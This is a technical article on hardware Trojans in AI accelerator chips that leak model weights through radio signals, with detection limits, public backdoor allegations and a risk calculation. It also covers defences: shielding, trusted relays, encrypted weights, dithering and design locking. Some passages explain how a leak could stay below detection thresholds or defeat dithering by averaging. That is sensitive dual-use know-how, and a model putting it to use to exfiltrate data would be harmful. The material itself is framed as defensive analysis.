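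| Over the air at 20 dB | 10 milliseconds | 40 hours |
| By cable at 50 dB, perfect transmitter | 2.7 hours | 4,600 years |
| By cable at 50 dB, imperfect transmitter | 1.2 seconds | 200 days |

Once the transmitter's distortion is stronger than the noise, a better instrument makes almost no difference. It would help to predict some of the distortion and subtract it too, for instance by measuring how the amplifier distorts the signal.

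### What the theorems leave out

The calculations above assume that the monitor knows exactly how strong the remainder should be on a clean chip. To hide a Trojan for one second, the attacker sets its power to about 0.0045% of the noise power. If the chip keeps leaking at that power, a perfect power detector with a 5% false alarm rate would miss the Trojan 93% of the time after one second but only 1% of the time after 400 seconds.

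No real detector is that stable. Thermal noise is proportional to absolute temperature, so warming the receiver by about 0.013 °C would increase the noise by the same 0.0045%. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude this kind of lasting uncertainty from their theorem and warn that the square-root law may fail when it is present. If the tester knows the expected power only to within 1%, a noise-like leak with 1% of that power could go undetected indefinitely. With equal noise at both receivers, the leak could carry about 290,000 bits per second, enough to transmit MobileNetV3-Large in ten minutes instead of 590 years.

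Process variation creates the same problem, because even a golden chip's distortion will differ slightly from the suspect chip's. The practical limit on detecting a well-scrambled leak may therefore depend more on how well the tester knows the clean chip than on how long the recording is.

The square-root law also doesn't cover behaviour that is already random. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the law for channels with a finite set of symbols, provided no mixture of the non-silent symbols looks exactly like silence to the monitor. Otherwise a sender could imitate silence while sending data. Similarly, *Low Probability of Detection Communication* cites a result in which a sender with enough secret key hides data at a constant rate in the timing of a queue.

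Wi-Fi devices wait a random time before sending many frames, to avoid colliding with other devices' transmissions. If a Trojan set those waits using encrypted data with the same distribution, the timing would look normal even in a noiseless recording. A designer might still catch it by checking the chip's random number generator.

Finally, the theorems assume that the monitor examines the part of the signal that contains the leak. The Trojan that leaks weights through the Wi-Fi preamble is well above the limit of detectability, but it passes the standard transmitter tests because they don't check the subcarriers it alters.

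## Deciding what a clean result is worth, and containing a chip that cannot be cleared

No test rules out every Trojan, so the owner of a chip that passes has to judge how much risk remains. That depends partly on how common Trojans are, which the public allegations so far don't show.

### What the public allegations established

In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Actel (later Microsemi) sold for military and industrial use. They scanned the commands of the chip's test interface and found undocumented functions, one of which required a 128-bit key. They extracted the key in about a day using a sensitive side-channel measurement, and estimated that ordinary power analysis would have taken 2,000 years. With the key, they could reprogram protected memory and access the customer's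 design, which Actel had advertised as impossible to read back.

*Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces statements from Microsemi and the researchers. Microsemi said that it disables the internal test facility in all shipped devices, and that only a customer's passcode can open it. The researchers answered that one key worked in four of the company's chip families. They added that a passcode protects the interface only if the customer also programs a special fuse, which Microsemi didn't tell customers about.

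Some news reports blamed China. Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012) argues that nothing supported this and that the function was probably a debugging feature. A foundry would find it very hard to add something so complex, although it might manage the small change needed to re-enable a disabled feature. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the team never accused China and that Microsemi later confirmed the function was its factory test interface. The access route was therefore real and dangerous, but it was probably part of the original design and not a Trojan.

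In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server circuit boards from the US company Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon were among the victims. According to Krebs (2018), Bloomberg countered the companies' firm denials with the accounts of six current and former senior officials. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies.

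Supermicro then hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware (Supermicro, 2018). The company's letter omits the firm's name and the number of boards tested. If an attacker had altered one board in 1,000, a random sample of 100 would miss the alteration 90% of the time.

Bloomberg never retracted the story, and its reporters returned to it in *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021). The article describes three incidents: malicious start-up code in Defense Department servers, malware that Intel downloaded from a supplier's update site, and an extra chip that the FBI warned companies about. Supermicro (2021) denied the new claims too, and China has rejected the allegations.

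The new report persuaded some sceptics. Schneier had doubted the 2018 story partly because nobody had published a photograph of the chip, but in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* he wrote, "I seem to have been wrong." The passage he quoted came from a security executive repeating what Air Force officials had told him. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, was less convinced, because the report relied on anonymous and second-hand sources and no spy chip had surfaced in public. The extra chip's existence remains unproven. Even if it existed, it would have been added to a board, so tests of the board's original chips could all come back clean.

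In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that buyers' H20 accelerators could be tracked and switched off remotely, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or allow remote control, and repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, so it isn't a finding against the chip (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). By August 2026, China was admitting a limited number of Nvidia's H200 accelerators under case-by-case licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Those licences don't clear the H20, because the H200 is a different product and trade policy affects such decisions.

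Most of the hardware problems in more recent news do not require a Trojan. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026), for example, covers firmware bypasses, counterfeit chips and an experiment in which flipping one bit in a graphics processor's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different check.

| Problem | Where it is | How to look for it |
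|---|---|---|
| Hardware Trojan | In the chip's circuitry | Logic, output, power, imaging and radio tests |
| Debugging feature left accessible | In the chip's original design | Search the test interface for undocumented commands |
| Flawed or malicious firmware | In rewritable memory | Compare the stored code with a trusted copy, then look for flaws in that copy |
| Extra chip or radio module | On the circuit board | Compare the board with its design and listen for unexpected transmissions |
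| Counterfeit chip | In place of the genuine one | Compare its package and internal layout with a genuine chip's |

A tester should inspect the board for an extra radio module as well as listen for transmissions. Such a module could send data over a mobile network even if the device's own Wi-Fi chip were clean, and it could stay silent while the tester listens.

### From a clean result to a remaining risk

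The lack of a confirmed Trojan doesn't show that Trojans are very rare. If laboratories had fully checked 300 randomly chosen chip designs and found none, the rate would probably be below 1%. No public survey comes close to that, and a well-designed Trojan is hard to find. The starting estimate, or prior, therefore depends on a judgement about who might want to attack this chip and who had the opportunity.

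Let *p* be the prior, *m* the chance that an infected chip passes every test, and *c* the chance that a clean chip does. After a clean result, the probability of a Trojan is

*pm*/(*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

Suppose the probability *p* that a chip contains a Trojan is 1% before testing, false alarms are negligible, and the chip passes two tests that each catch 90% of Trojans. The remaining risk depends heavily on whether the two tests miss the same Trojans.

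| Relationship between the tests | Infected chips that pass both | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Their misses are independent | 1% | 0.01% |
| The second catches half of what the first misses | 5% | 0.05% |
| Both miss the same Trojans | 10% | 0.1% |
| Neither can detect this kind of Trojan | 100% | 1% |

The last row applies to a leak that exists only in the wireless signal, when the tester has only checked the accelerator's outputs and searched for rare triggers. Even if both tests work perfectly, the risk of such a leak stays at 1%.

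In practice, the prior covers several kinds of Trojan. Suppose the 1% consists of 0.8% for Trojans that the two tests can detect and 0.2% for wireless-only leaks. After two independent clean results, the probability of a Trojan is about 0.21%. Nearly all of that is for wireless leaks, so repeating the same kind of test would hardly help. A clean result from a radio test that catches 90% of these leaks would reduce the total to about 0.03%.

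A positive result needs the same care. Suppose the prior probability that a chip contains a Trojan is 1%, and a test catches 90% of Trojans but raises false alarms on 5% of clean chips. Only about 15% of the chips it flags will contain a Trojan. The tester should retest the flagged chips with a different method before throwing them away.

The risk also applies more often to a whole design than to a single device, because chips made from the same masks usually share any Trojan. For an owner of 5,000 identical cameras, a remaining risk of 0.01% mostly means a small chance that all 5,000 are infected.

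Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose a leaked model would cost this owner $2 million, and a measure that prevents the leak costs $2 per camera, or $10,000 in total. At a 1% risk, the average loss without the measure is $20,000, so it is worth buying, but at 0.01% the average loss is $200, so it is not. The 90% detection rates are the least reliable input to such a calculation, because most published rates come from Trojans the researchers chose themselves.

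### Shielding or removing the radio

If the risk is still too high, the owner can try to make a Trojan useless without finding it. Schneier argues for research into building trustworthy systems from untrustworthy parts, much as the internet's designers built a reliable network from unreliable parts.

The simplest way to stop a wireless leak is to keep the signal from reaching the attacker. A metal enclosure that weakens the signal by 60 dB cuts its power by a factor of a million. In open space, power falls with the square of distance, so a range of 100 metres shrinks to about 10 centimetres. The owner can measure the protection by putting a known transmitter inside and a receiver outside.

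The device then needs a cable to communicate, and the enclosure needs filters where cables enter and metal mesh over its cooling vents. A gap or an unfiltered power lead can undo much of the protection.

Removing the radio is cheaper if it is a separate chip. If it is on the same chip as the accelerator, the owner can replace the antenna with a resistor that absorbs the signal, although a faint signal may still escape from the chip and its wiring. Switching Wi-Fi off in software stops the Trojan that alters the preamble, but a different Trojan could turn the transmitter back on.

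### Using a separate radio and rebuilding each frame

A device that has to communicate wirelessly can use an accelerator and a radio from different suppliers. The accelerator passes only message bits to the radio, which generates the whole waveform, including the preamble, so a Trojan in the radio can't reach the weights and a Trojan in the accelerator can't alter the preamble. If each chip has an independent 1% chance of containing a Trojan designed for this attack, the chance that both do is 0.01%. That chance is higher if the chips share a foundry or a third-party circuit block.

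The owner can put a device with a built-in radio in a shielded box with a trusted relay. The relay decodes each frame to bits, builds a new frame from them and transmits that outside the box. This removes data hidden in the amplitude, phase or frequency of the original signal. An ordinary signal booster wouldn't remove it, because it would copy the whole signal, including any subcarriers weakened to hide data.

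The relay doesn't remove data hidden in the message bits or in the time between frames. It can hide the timing by sending frames on a fixed schedule, but this adds delay and wastes some capacity. To keep hidden data out of the message bits, trusted hardware has to control what the device may send. A Trojan can leak far less data through a camera that needs to report only "person" or "no person" than through one that streams video.

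A second radio adds a chip, takes up board space and uses more power. The case for adding one is inferred from how the parts connect. Barbaza and colleagues did not test it, because they demonstrated their leak with an ordinary receiver and no relay. A designer could test it by connecting the infected transmitter from that study to a relay and checking whether the rogue receiver still recovers any leaked data.

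### Keeping the weights encrypted

If weights are encrypted in storage and in separate memory chips, a Trojan that reads them there gets only scrambled data. But the accelerator has to compute with unencrypted weights, so the chip decrypts them shortly before they reach the arithmetic units. A Trojan connected after that point can still copy them.

The decryption key also becomes a target, because it is much shorter than the model and would leak far sooner. An attacker with the key still needs the encrypted weights, which might come from a software update or another device. The owner should therefore encrypt each device's copy with a different key, so that the attacker has to obtain the copy from that device.

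The number of decryption circuits needed depends on how fast the accelerator reads weights. A circuit that decrypts 16 bytes per clock cycle, at a billion cycles per second, handles 16 gigabytes per second. A camera that reads a 22-megabyte model 30 times per second needs only 0.66 gigabytes per second, so one circuit is more than enough. A data-centre accelerator that reads 4.8 terabytes per second would need 300.

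Encryption also helps the tester by confining the unprotected weights to a smaller part of the chip. An imaging laboratory can start with the wires that leave the decryption circuit.

### Hardware dithering

Kapatsori and colleagues tried to mask the hidden signal with random variation, a method they call hardware dithering. Their encryption chip has four adjustable voltages that set the strength and frequency of its radio pulses. The manufacturer normally fixes their values after production to compensate for process variation. With dithering, a random number generator picks a new combination of voltages from memory for every bit the chip sends. All the combinations keep the transmission within its specification.

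A foundry can't remove the adjustable voltages without breaking the chip. It also doesn't know the combinations, which the owner loads after fabrication. The team added only the random number generator and the memory, but a foundry could still tamper with either.

Dithering was tested on the manufactured chip whose Trojan had let a rogue receiver recover the encryption key without error. With dithering on, the rogue receiver got 49.3% of the bits wrong over 100 packets, about as many as by guessing, while the legitimate receiver made no errors.

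That is a strong result, but it covers only one Trojan and one way of reading it. The receiver read each packet separately, but this Trojan sends the same key repeatedly, so a receiver could average the raw measurements across packets. Suppose the random variation has a standard deviation five times the size of the Trojan's change. A single reading of a key bit would be wrong about 46% of the time, but the average of 1,000 readings would be wrong about 0.08% of the time. Dithering may therefore slow a leak of repeated data without stopping it.

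It works poorly against the Wi-Fi preamble leak. Changing the power of the whole frame wouldn't help, because the rogue receiver compares subcarriers with one another. The radio could instead weaken each data-carrying subcarrier by an extra 15% at random, in half of all frames. The receiver could still tell that the Trojan hadn't weakened a subcarrier that arrived at full strength and had weakened one that arrived doubly weakened, so only half the readings would be ambiguous. Ignoring noise, nine copies of the model would leave 0.2% of its bits unresolved, and 24 copies would leave fewer than one in 10 million.

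Dithering can also hide a Trojan during laboratory tests, because it changes the signal at random. The designer should let testers hold the settings constant.

### Locking or disguising the design

A designer can also make a Trojan harder to insert. Sisejkovic and colleagues compare four ways to do this.

Logic locking adds gates that need a secret key. For example, an XOR gate flips a wire's value if its key bit is 1. The designer mixes XOR gates with XNOR gates, which flip the value if the key bit is 0, so a foundry can't tell from the layout which key bits are correct. The owner loads the key after fabrication. The extra gates take up area and can slow the chip, and an attacker who has both the layout and a working chip can use a satisfiability solver to rule out wrong keys.

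Filler circuits occupy the empty space where a foundry might put a Trojan. Kapatsori and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker may recognise and remove the filler, and that the filler can increase idle power use and disturb nearby analogue circuits.

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and another adds some of the wiring, so the first never gets the complete circuit. The two foundries must be compatible, and using both adds cost and handling.

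Camouflaging makes different gates look alike, mainly to stop people from copying a finished chip. It doesn't hide the design from the foundry, which still has to know what to build. It also makes imaging less useful, since look-alike cells already hid some changes on the 28-nanometre chip.

These measures don't help with a chip that already exists, and they don't remove a Trojan that was already in a purchased design block. They may also do little against the Wi-Fi Trojan. Large memories are easy to recognise in a layout, and the preamble follows a public standard, so an attacker can use both as reference points even in a locked design.

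### Choosing measures for a device

| Measure | Phone | Drone | Data-centre rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield or remove the radio | Only in a secure room | On flights that need no radio link | Yes |
| Separate radio or trusted relay | If the designer plans for it | Yes, if weight and power allow | Trusted gateway on the cable |
| Encrypted weights | Yes, with a key for each phone | Yes, with a key for each drone | Yes, if the accelerator is fast enough at decryption |
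| Dithering | In a new radio design | In a new radio design | No radio to protect |
| Locking and related methods | Before fabrication | Before fabrication | Before fabrication |

A phone's owner can change very little about its hardware. The company that supplies the AI model can keep its most valuable weights on a server, but this slows responses and makes the phone depend on a connection.

A drone that streams video sends enough frames to leak a small model during a few flights, so a separate radio justifies its added weight if the model is valuable. The owner should also expect to lose some drones. An enemy who recovers one can attack its chip directly, as Skorobogatov and Woods did with the chip they studied, so no drone should carry a key that unlocks the models on other drones.

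A data-centre rack is the easiest to isolate from radio attacks, because its accelerators already communicate by cable. The owner can inspect the boards for radio modules, shield the room and limit what leaves through the network. A remote shutdown like the one China's regulator asked about would need an incoming command, which a trusted gateway could block if it could detect it. The gateway couldn't stop a Trojan that shuts the chip down on a timer, so an owner who can't tolerate an outage needs spare capacity on another supplier's chips.
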